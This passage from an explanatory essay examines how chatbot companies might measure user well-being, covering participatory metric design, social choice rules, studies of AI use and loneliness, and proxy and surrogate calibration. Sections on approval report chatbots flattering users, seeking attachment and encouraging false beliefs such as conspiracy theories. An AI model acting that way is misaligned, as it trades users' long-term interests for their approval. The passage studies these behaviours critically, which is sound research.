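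The project changed what the charity was willing to measure. The group rejected long questionnaires, because people who urgently need money shouldn't have to fill them in first. It also decided that the charity's different activities needed different measures. One promising candidate is whether people have the time, space and resources to plan for the future. What Works Wellbeing, a UK research centre, reports that Turn2us is applying the model throughout its operations. But when Alexandrova and Fabian wrote their paper, the group had no validated scale, and they admit that most of the work had gone into defining thriving. The project is good evidence that such a group can agree on what to measure, but nobody has yet tested whether the resulting metric would work better than the questions it was meant to replace.

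### A survey built with the people who answer it

A project at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands was, however, tested. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes My Wellness Check, a survey the three researchers designed during the COVID-19 pandemic to tell the university what its students and staff needed. They treat the arrangement as a feedback loop, like a thermostat, in which the survey is the sensor and people at the university carry out the other steps.

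The designers drew on standard scales, interviewed about 15 students and 7 staff members, and asked university leaders to comment on proposed questions. About 40 students then completed a draft survey over video chat and said aloud what they thought of each item. This added topics that general scales omit, such as the quality of people's workspace at home. After each round, between 20 and 40 students, counsellors, deans and administrators read several hundred written answers and proposed responses. When home workspaces turned out to predict well-being strongly, the university paid for ergonomic desks and chairs, a remedy it would not have identified from a life-satisfaction score alone.

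In June 2021 the designers randomly assigned students to My Wellness Check or one of two established questionnaires. The 1,719 students who finished also rated their life satisfaction. Their other answers accounted for 75% of the variation in those ratings (R² = 0.75) with My Wellness Check, 51% with the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale and 42% with a scale made for college students. Students also found the new survey more worthwhile, though more tiring.

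This doesn't show that participation made the difference. My Wellness Check had 79 items, many more than the other scales, and a model with more predictors nearly always fits better. The designers had also used earlier rounds to see which items predicted life satisfaction. With the checkbox items alone, R² fell to 0.53, about the same as for the Warwick-Edinburgh scale. Experts had also chosen life satisfaction as the outcome to predict. If participation matters because people may reject the experts' definition of well-being, predicting that definition well is an odd test of success. It is safer to conclude only that involving students did not ruin the survey as a measure. As van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge, nobody statistically evaluated the actions that followed, so we don't know whether the desks helped.

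### Weights and principles for AI systems

Participants in both projects could discuss what mattered in ordinary language, but an algorithm needs numbers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed a way to get those numbers from people with no technical training. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food from shops with organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched donations by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer, but volunteers would have to drive further.

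The researchers recruited 23 people from four groups: the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each participant chose which of two possible recipients should get the food, over a series of pairs that differed in factors such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation. A program learned from these choices how much weight the person gave each factor, so that it could score recipients by a weighted sum, much as a feed scores posts.

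Participants could also set the weights directly, compare the two versions and pick the one that better matched their beliefs. For each donation, *WeBuildAI* then used every participant's model to rank all the possible recipients and combined the rankings with the Borda rule. With *m* recipients, each ranking gave *m* − 1 points to the recipient in first place, *m* − 2 to the second and so on down to zero, and the recipient with the most points went to the top of the list. A member of staff saw the ranked list with an explanation and made the final decision.

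When tested on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without hurting efficiency. The models of individual participants also seem to have been accurate. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The same procedure could set the weights in a chatbot's grade. People would compare pairs of chatbots, one more helpful and the other less likely to do harm, and the program would estimate how much weight they give to each quality.

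In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for principles instead of weights. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to choose between possible responses. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, its researchers asked 1,002 US adults what the principles should be. Participants could propose principles and vote on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of the statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training couldn't implement.

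The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular statements. They sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by what they call group-aware consensus:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. If 95% of A and 40% of B support a statement, 78.5% of all participants support it, but its consensus score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. Multiplying the two support rates protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes.

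About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's version matched one trained on Anthropic's in language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. However, the researchers had no direct way to check whether either model followed its principles. They also made many choices themselves, such as setting the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. The researchers, not the public, chose the tests of whether the model had improved.

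Some newer projects let participants choose what counts as success. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) worked with archivists, platform owners, researchers and publishers to turn their values into ways of evaluating a recommender for digital archives, though no archive had yet used the metrics. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a committee of citizens defined the kinds of impact that public funding should have, and these became parameters of the algorithm that divided the money between projects. Afterwards each participant received a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share of the virtual budget, and there was also a receipt for each of the committee's values.

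### Three rules, three metrics

Asking everyone doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. Suppose a chatbot has three equally large groups of users, and the company is choosing between three metrics. Each group rates, from 0 to 10, how much it would benefit if the company used each metric to guide its decisions. The numbers are invented.

| Metric | Students | Shift workers | People living alone | Average | Lowest score |
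|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Time pressure | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Life satisfaction | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 |

Loneliness has the highest average, because people living alone would gain so much. In a vote, time pressure wins by two groups to one, with students and shift workers both choosing it. It also wins under the Borda rule, with 4 points against 3 for life satisfaction and 2 for loneliness. If the company guarantees every group at least 5, only life satisfaction qualifies, although it is no group's first choice.

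Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the shift workers claimed 10 for time pressure and 0 for loneliness, the averages would become 6.0 and 4.7, and they would get the metric they wanted. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. One rule settles each choice between two options by a separate vote that records only which option each person prefers. Another draws one participant at random and follows her preferences. A single model can reproduce this lottery's average effect on people without a draw. These results assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of measurable features, as in *WeBuildAI*. The paper also shows how to maximise average benefit while limiting the harm to any group, which is close to the guarantee in the example.

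Most chatbot developers have no explicit rule and train on the pooled comparisons of all their raters, which can give minorities less weight than their numbers warrant. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, warn that the outcome may be an average that fits no group.

A guaranteed minimum seems the most defensible rule for a metric meant to protect well-being, since a company can hardly claim to serve users who would gain almost nothing. But someone has to set the minimum. If it were 4 instead of 5, loneliness would also qualify and would be chosen for its higher average. A technical procedure could make such a choice without anyone noticing. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulated a health model with a single adjustable weight between the views of a community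 and those of physicians. The program learned the weight from the data and moved it towards the physicians as the community's feedback became noisier. This makes sense if both groups are estimating the same fact. But if they disagree about what matters, people who express themselves less consistently would lose influence for that reason alone.

### Answering questions and having a say

Users who click thumbs-up and paid raters who compare replies supply data, but they cannot decide that the company should stop training on thumbs ratings and ask about loneliness instead. Zent and colleagues use a scale of participation from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership, and they criticise projects that promise to empower people but only consult them.

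Settings and controls don't close this gap. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) distinguishes control over how a recommender operates from power over its design and evaluation. A user might tell her feed to show fewer political posts while the company still judges the feed by time spent on it. Contributing to the system may not be enough either. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), many people can each supply a component, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems centrally, and they say this is not collective governance.

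A useful test is whether the participants could have made the organisation use a different metric. The Turn2us group could, and it rejected the standard metrics. The food-rescue participants came close. They set the weights, but the researchers had selected the factors from earlier interviews and kept those with reliable data. The Americans who voted on Anthropic's principles influenced how a model was trained, but not how anyone judged the result.

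### Objections

A company with a billion users cannot include them all in a working group. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that coproduction may be wrong for national or international statistics, where governments rely on broad consultations. For intermediate scales, What Works Wellbeing summarises their advice as working in depth with a small, diverse group and then checking the result with a large survey. Zent and colleagues suggest online communities, which already have shared norms and ways of settling disputes. These methods don't give every user a say, but a company that can run an A/B test on millions of people can also ask a thousand of them whether its metric makes sense and let a smaller group propose a better one.

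The people who take part are rarely typical. All but one of the food-rescue participants were white, and none was a client of the food pantries, although clients' meals depended on the outcome. Lee and colleagues explain that clients seldom know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff spoke on their behalf. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by age, gender, income and region, but screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI after pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data. Targeted recruitment and random selection can reduce such gaps. Teaching participants about the technology first can also help, and Huang and colleagues recommend this for communities with little experience of AI.

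A majority can outvote a minority even in a representative sample. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI amounts to majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when it is talking to someone who rejects them. The consensus score partly addresses this objection, since a small group could block a statement by opposing it strongly. But the score leaves out contested statements, and metrics are hardest to choose where people disagree. Huang and colleagues concede that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

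Companies may also use consultation as cover for decisions they have already made. Alexandrova and Fabian admit there is no simple fix. It helps if participants can see what difference they made. Turn2us sent its workshop participants a document headed "You said, we did", and the receipts in *Komitee Equal Shares* serve the same purpose.

Organisers should also be prepared for participants to say no. *Power to the People?* (2022) counts abstaining as a form of participation, and Alexandrova and Fabian accept that coproduction may end without any measure. A company that rules out this result in advance is only asking participants for their approval.

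Measurement experts may worry that lay participants will produce technically poor measures. In health research, patients often help to write a questionnaire, but statisticians test it last and can drop a question that patients consider crucial because the answers have the wrong statistical properties. Alexandrova and Fabian would rather accept some loss of precision than always give statisticians the final word. Outsiders also notice different things. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants each mapped how a public algorithm called Avola was governed. They added organisations and connections missing from the official register, and staff of civil society groups asked about channels for complaints.

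Any single indicator leaves out something that somebody values, however many people helped to choose it. *Between Thickness and Comparability* (2026) criticizes the World Happiness Report for this. The report ranks countries by people's answers to the ladder question, which makes countries easy to compare but doesn't show what people had in mind when they answered. The paper proposes adding a few explicitly value-laden dimensions and showing them side by side, so that people can argue about them. A company could monitor well-being this way without combining the dimensions into one score. A feed that ranks posts by a single score has to combine them, and its users can dispute the weights only if the company publishes them.

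## Do usage and user ratings track well-being?

A company that runs a chatbot or a feed already measures how much people use the product and how they rate it. If either measure tracked users' well-being, the company could use it as a proxy instead of creating a new survey. Researchers have compared both with what people report about their lives, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Amount of use

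Anthropic's December 2026 study of Claude users made the most direct comparison between usage and well-being. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March, heard back from 624 of them in September, and matched their answers with records of their use. Participants rated their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that minutes, days and number of conversations on the Claude.ai chatbot had almost no relationship to any of these ratings, even among the heaviest users. Among users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, heavier use went with slightly higher life satisfaction and capability.

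How deliberately people used AI was more informative. People who described their use as a choice they controlled rather than a habit gave higher ratings on all four measures. The correlations were 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so deliberate use accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge and 3% in life satisfaction.

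The contrast between deliberate use and amount of use may be smaller than it looks. Amount of use came from the company's records, but deliberate use was self-reported, as was well-being. Someone who tends to describe herself favourably will give high answers on both, which creates a correlation even if neither affects the other. Anthropic also wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and 72% of the original group did not answer the second survey. The study was also observational, so it cannot establish causation.

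Other studies link heavier use to lower well-being. In a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversations did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. People who used ChatGPT more each day were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This doesn't show that heavier use caused these differences, because participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The same problem affects a Harvard-led study that Faisal mentions, in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression.

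Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters and often treat them as friends or partners, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who had talked to the characters intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. This association ran mainly through time with other people. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of that time was associated with about 0.14 higher well-being. The product, −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02, is tiny. Both links come from answers to the second survey, so the order of events is uncertain. Someone who loses touch with her friends might then turn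 to a chatbot.

An earlier experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found a benefit. Some participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. The study measured loneliness before and after each session, so it mostly captured short-term relief. Users could feel this relief and still have slightly lower well-being a year later.

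### Taking AI away

To find out how AI affects its users, researchers have to change whether people use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most of them mainly for productivity. The Stanford-led team randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

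Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03, so a gap this large would arise by luck about 3% of the time if there were no effect). A drop of that size would leave a person of average loneliness less lonely than about 54% of people, instead of 50%. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be almost twice as large or close to zero. Two weeks after the fourteen days ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). But the researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being at either point.

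People in the fourteen-day group also reported more social support and more in-person contact, without working measurably less. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI can displace social contact even when nobody uses it for company. This may be happening among Claude users too. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's full report, says that ratings of relationships held steady over six months but that 7% of people had turned to AI instead of asking someone for help.

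Random assignment makes this trial the best evidence here about cause, but the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew how long they were giving up AI, and people who expect a break to bring them closer to others may report that it did. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. If those who left the one-day group had the busiest social lives, the group would look lonelier than it was. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured. They also accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, who may have relied on it less than most.

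### How use can matter without a correlation

Anthropic found almost no correlation between AI use and well-being, while an experiment by Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI made people less lonely. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiment also found no effect on broader well-being, and Anthropic's four ratings covered loneliness only indirectly, through relationships. Even if both studies had measured the same outcome, AI use could affect that outcome and still have almost no correlation with it.

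A correlation among users compares people who use AI a lot with people who use it a little, and the two groups may have differed before they began using it. The numbers below are invented.

| Well-being, out of 10 | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Effect of AI | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| What a survey would record | 6.9 | 6.9 |

In this example, heavy users had slightly better lives to begin with, perhaps because they had more interesting jobs. AI made everyone worse off and heavy users most of all, but a survey would find no difference between the groups. In general:

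observed gap = gap that would exist without AI + difference in AI's effect

Here the two terms are 0.2 and −0.2, and they cancel.

The effect may also not depend on how much people use AI. If people become lonelier because they ask a chatbot instead of a colleague, a few questions a day might be enough. Light and heavy users would then be affected about equally, and comparing them would not reveal the harm. The experiment fits this explanation: the effect of giving up AI hardly varied with how long people had been using it each day (p = 0.97). The effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for more months or years.

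AI could also help some people and harm others. One user might use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation and then have it, while another might talk to the chatbot instead of having the conversation. The average effect could be close to zero even though both users were affected.

Finally, small effects produce small correlations. If the heavier-using half of a group were 0.10 standard deviations lonelier than the other half, the correlation between use and loneliness would be about 0.05. With 2,192 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.04, so even a study as large as Anthropic's could barely distinguish this correlation from zero.

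Amount of use is therefore a poor proxy for well-being. A rise in minutes doesn't show that a chatbot is helping people, and cutting minutes might not protect anyone, since people who used AI for a short time each day gained about as much from stopping as those who used it for hours.

### Approval

Ratings at least record an opinion, but people can like an AI's replies for reasons that have little to do with how the replies affect them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, people rated the flattering chatbot more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the flattery caused these differences. A company that tracked ratings and return visits would probably have seen both improve while its users became less willing to repair their conflicts.

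People can also come to enjoy a chatbot less while wanting to return to it more. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, reported in 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less and less but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of heavy use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. For these users, ratings would have fallen while usage rose, and neither would have tracked their well-being.

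*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of ratings, found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to Claude conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. The researchers call such conversations potentially disempowering. The pattern held in every subject area, in a set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. In a separate set of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

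Ratings did fall below average when users had acted against their values, for example by sending a relative or former partner a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. This is partly circular, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, but it suggests that ratings are better evidence once people have seen the consequences. By contrast, most people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement still believed it, which may be why their ratings stayed high.

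This evidence is observational, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. *Who's in Charge?* also acknowledges that people may sincerely want to defer to an AI on some decisions, so their approval would not be a mistake in those cases. A reward model also need not copy the bias in raw ratings. The researchers had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected replies using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. This selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

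Acting on advice takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up, so it might be a better sign that the advice was good. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about three quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, but their well-being was no higher than the control group's. Because the control group also talked to the chatbot, this shows only that personal advice did no more good than small talk. A single 20-minute conversation is also a weak test of how months of advice might affect people.

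People don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted poorly justified moral advice from an AI. People can also like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 600 people on how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between oneself and a malaria charity. Participants preferred a chatbot's advice to another person's, but neither changed how they divided the money. The experiment didn't measure well-being, but it shows that a preference for an adviser is weak evidence that the adviser had any effect.

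### Alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that these failures have a common cause, alignment myopia, which they define as a narrow focus on users' immediate preferences with too little attention to later effects. When people rate a reply, they have already felt most of its benefits, such as relief or saved time, but the harms build up over many conversations. Training on these ratings therefore rewards replies for their benefits without accounting for their harms. The table summarizes the four areas where Denton and colleagues expect this to matter.

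| Area | Benefits that show up in ratings | Costs that may build up later |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work | Weaker recall, critical thinking and expertise |
| Social life | Advice, company, practice | Less skill with people and less patience for disagreement |
| Feelings | Comfort at any hour | Dependence and lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | A place to explore without judgement | Less trust in one's own judgement |

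Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on as they gradually lost expertise. They also recognise that AI can do lasting good, for example when someone practises a difficult conversation and then feels more confident in the real one. They say training is only one cause of the harms they describe.

The argument is convincing about what immediate ratings leave out, but it is less clear how much harm results. Many of the problems in the table are risks that researchers have only begun to study, and the measured effects on well-being so far are small or absent. Ratings collected later might miss some harms too. If a chatbot makes people lonelier by answering questions they used to ask their colleagues, its usefulness is part of the cause. A user could still be satisfied with it a month later and never think of the conversations she didn't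 have, so the company would notice the loss only if it asked about her social life.

### The case for approval

Anderson and colleagues want chatbots trained for long-term well-being, but they accept that immediate ratings work well when people can judge success on the spot. A user can tell whether an answer followed her instructions, explained something clearly or produced working code. Much of what people ask chatbots to do is of this kind.

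Even on personal matters, users know things nobody else does. The woman who asks about her boyfriend's slow replies knows how he behaves when they are together, what she wants from the relationship and how much honesty she can take that evening. If a company ignored her rating because its experts thought another reply would be better for her, it would be imposing its own view of a good life.

Ratings are also plentiful and immediate, and each one is tied to a particular reply. A developer can learn from them within hours that an update has made answers confusing. A monthly survey would be too slow for this.

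Most of the evidence against user approval as a measure of well-being comes from asking people too early, as in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. Asking the same people again later would fix some of the problem without handing the judgement to an expert.

### More promising signals

The most natural signal to add is regret, measured by asking people some weeks later whether they would take the same advice again. This respects their own judgement, and by then they know more. So far, the evidence for it comes mainly from purchases and from users who reported regret without being asked. It would also miss harms that people never discover, such as a false belief they still hold. Anderson and colleagues propose measuring progress towards users' own goals as well, and note that validated questionnaires exist for several such outcomes. However, they don't report that any chatbot trained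 this way improved anyone's life.

The quantitative evidence for deliberate use as a proxy for well-being comes from one company's survey of its own customers. The metric would also be easy to game. A pop-up that made users confirm they had meant to open the app might raise their scores without changing anything else.

Time with other people is a stronger candidate for a proxy, since both the companion study and the fourteen-day experiment linked it to well-being or loneliness. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues estimated that the extra time people spent socialising after a week without AI accounted for 0.025 standard deviations of the fall in loneliness (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.057). But more time with others is not better for everyone, and a chatbot that pushed people to socialise could be tiresome, or dangerous for someone with a violent partner.

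How capable people feel is the least expected candidate. It was the only one of Anthropic's four ratings that fell over the six months, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 according to Huxiu. The fall was three times as large among people aged 18 to 24, a quarter of whom said AI had made one of their skills worse. In the experiment, people who had given up AI for fourteen days felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent two weeks afterwards (p = 0.004).

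The two studies could agree by coincidence. The difference in competence was not significant at the end of the fourteen days. Anthropic found that rising use of Claude did not explain the fall, and it points out that many young people start a course or a job in September. It also interviewed people about their skills, and 80% said they had improved one or learned a new one. These results give a company enough reason to monitor how capable its users feel, but it shouldn't train a chatbot to raise their ratings of their own capability, because flattery might raise them too.

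## How can a short-term proxy be calibrated against a long-term outcome?

Regret, time with other people and a sense of capability all seem plausible as short-term proxies for well-being. Before relying on one, a company needs to know whether product changes that improve it also improve well-being months later, and by how much. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because measuring how long patients live can take many years. They often use a measure that is available sooner, such as tumour size, which they call a surrogate.

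### Surrogates in medicine

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, explains, a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. His main criterion is that the surrogate captures all of the treatment's influence on the outcome. Once a doctor knows how far a patient's tumour has shrunk, learning whether the patient took the drug or a placebo should not improve her prediction of his survival. In symbols, with Y for the outcome, W for the treatment and S for the surrogate:

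Y ⊥ W | S

Prentice's requirement is that once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment as well doesn't help predict the outcome. If a chatbot company used ratings as its surrogate, the ratings would have to reflect everything about a new version that could affect users' lives. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

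A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome is relatively easy to show, but it can mislead badly. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts how a drug won approval because it suppressed certain irregular heartbeats, which people who die of heart problems are more likely to have had. Later trials linked the drug to more cardiac deaths. In this surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Even without a reversal, a surrogate can leave doctors unsure whether a treatment works. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) cites the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which won accelerated approval for reducing plaque in the brain although two large trials disagreed about whether it helped patients.

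The paradox can arise in three ways. One is that the treatment also affects the outcome along a path that bypasses the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a cancer treatment with a long-term risk of lethal side effects. In a simple linear model:

total effect = (effect on surrogate × surrogate's effect on outcome) + direct effect

Suppose a more flattering chatbot raises users' satisfaction with its replies by 0.5 points, and each of those points adds 0.2 points to life satisfaction. If flattery also costs users 0.15 points by making them slower to settle quarrels, the total effect is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.15 = −0.05. (These numbers, like those in the other chatbot examples below, are invented.)

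A hidden common cause can also produce the paradox. People with plenty of free time watch a lot on a streaming service and keep their subscriptions, but a change that increases viewing doesn't give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a platform that ignores such causes will overestimate long-term effects and may raise engagement while losing users.

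Finally, averages can hide differences between people. Suppose a change leads sociable users to spend much more time with friends, which barely affects their well-being, and isolated users to spend slightly less, which hurts them. Average time with friends would rise while average well-being fell.

### The surrogate index

One proxy is unlikely to carry all of a product's effects, but several together might come close. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. They need two sets of data: an experiment too recent for anyone to know the outcome, and older records that include both the short-term measures and the outcome. A chatbot company could apply the method like this:

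1. Using older records, fit a model that predicts users' well-being after six months from their first two weeks of data.
2. Run a two-week A/B test and use the model to predict each participant's well-being six months on. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the old version's users from the average for the new version's users. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

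With a linear model, the estimated long-term effect is found by multiplying the effect on each proxy by its coefficient and adding the results. Suppose each extra weekly hour with friends predicts 0.04 points more life satisfaction, and each point of regret about the chatbot's advice predicts 0.10 points less. A version of the chatbot that adds half an hour a week with friends and 0.1 points of regret then has an estimated effect of 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 points of life satisfaction.

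The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **No hidden confounding of the treatment.** Nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the new version and how they fare. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** The change affects well-being only through the proxies, and no hidden cause drives both the proxies and well-being. This is Prentice's criterion, applied to the whole set of proxies and the users' known characteristics.
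- **Comparability.** The proxies predict well-being in the new experiment just as they did in the older records.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to show how calibration can fail. If the older records come from informative adverts, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an index built on those records wrongly predicts more sales. Adding a second proxy, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error.

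A company can't confirm the assumptions from these two datasets, since neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. Even infinitely many trials could not verify many of the criteria proposed for surrogates. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that these criteria depend on how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related within the same person. Nobody can observe one person both with and without the treatment.

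Researchers can test the index on a case where they already know the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme in California. They learned the relationship between early and later employment at three sites and used it to predict the programme's effect at a fourth, Riverside. Their prediction from six quarters of data came close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

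*Estimating long term treatment effects* repeated the exercise on nine long trials in development economics, with less success. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. That error is small for a large programme but serious for AI products, since giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations. The size of the error didn't depend on how accurately the model predicted people's outcomes in the older data. A company therefore can't assume that a model that accurately predicts who will be happy can also predict which product changes will make people happier.

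Unlike a training course, a new ranking formula in an online product keeps affecting users after the test, and *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) shows that this biases the usual surrogate estimates. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. Instead of relying on these assumptions, they find past experiments whose effects developed similarly over the first 20 days, and use the effects those experiments had by day 55 to predict the new one's. Their method treats each experiment, not each user, as a data point.

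### Scoring a proxy on past experiments

A platform with many completed experiments can check whether the changes that raised a proxy also raised the outcome. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) describes a score for this, developed at Google and called proxy quality. It is the correlation, across experiments, between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome. The score uses the measured effect on the proxy because that is what a team sees when deciding whether to launch a change.

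The measured effect is the true effect plus sampling noise, which comes from the luck of who lands in which group. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. The noise is unrelated to the true effects, so it doesn't change the covariance, but it does add to the variance of the measured effect:

quality = Cov(true effect on outcome, true effect on proxy) ÷ √[Var(true effect on outcome) × (Var(true effect on proxy) + noise variance)]

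Dividing the top and bottom by the standard deviations of the two true effects gives a simpler form:

quality = correlation between true effects ÷ √(1 + noise ratio)

The noise ratio is the noise variance divided by the variance of the true effects on the proxy. It is low when the proxy responds strongly to product changes or when the experiment is large.

Suppose a company is choosing between two proxies. Proxy A is a question about regret. True effects on it correlate at 0.9 with those on well-being, but few people answer it and its noise ratio is 8. Proxy B is a thumbs rating with a correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.5625. Proxy A scores 0.9 ÷ √9 = 0.30 and proxy B scores 0.5 ÷ √1.5625 = 0.40, so proxy B is the better guide in a small experiment, despite its lower correlation.

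With sixteen times as many users, both noise ratios fall to a sixteenth of their original values. Proxy A then scores 0.9 ÷ √1.5 ≈ 0.73 and proxy B scores 0.5 ÷ √1.035 ≈ 0.49. The better proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment, and A scores higher than B once the sample is about 2.8 times its original size.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also link the score to the chance of getting the direction of an effect right. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero:

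chance of the same sign = ½ + arcsin(quality) ÷ π

| | Quality, original sample | Chance of the right sign | Quality, sixteen times the sample | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A (regret) | 0.30 | 60% | 0.73 | 76% |
| Proxy B (thumbs) | 0.40 | 63% | 0.49 | 66% |

A coin toss would get the sign right half the time, so in the smaller experiment neither proxy adds much.

### The problem of shared luck

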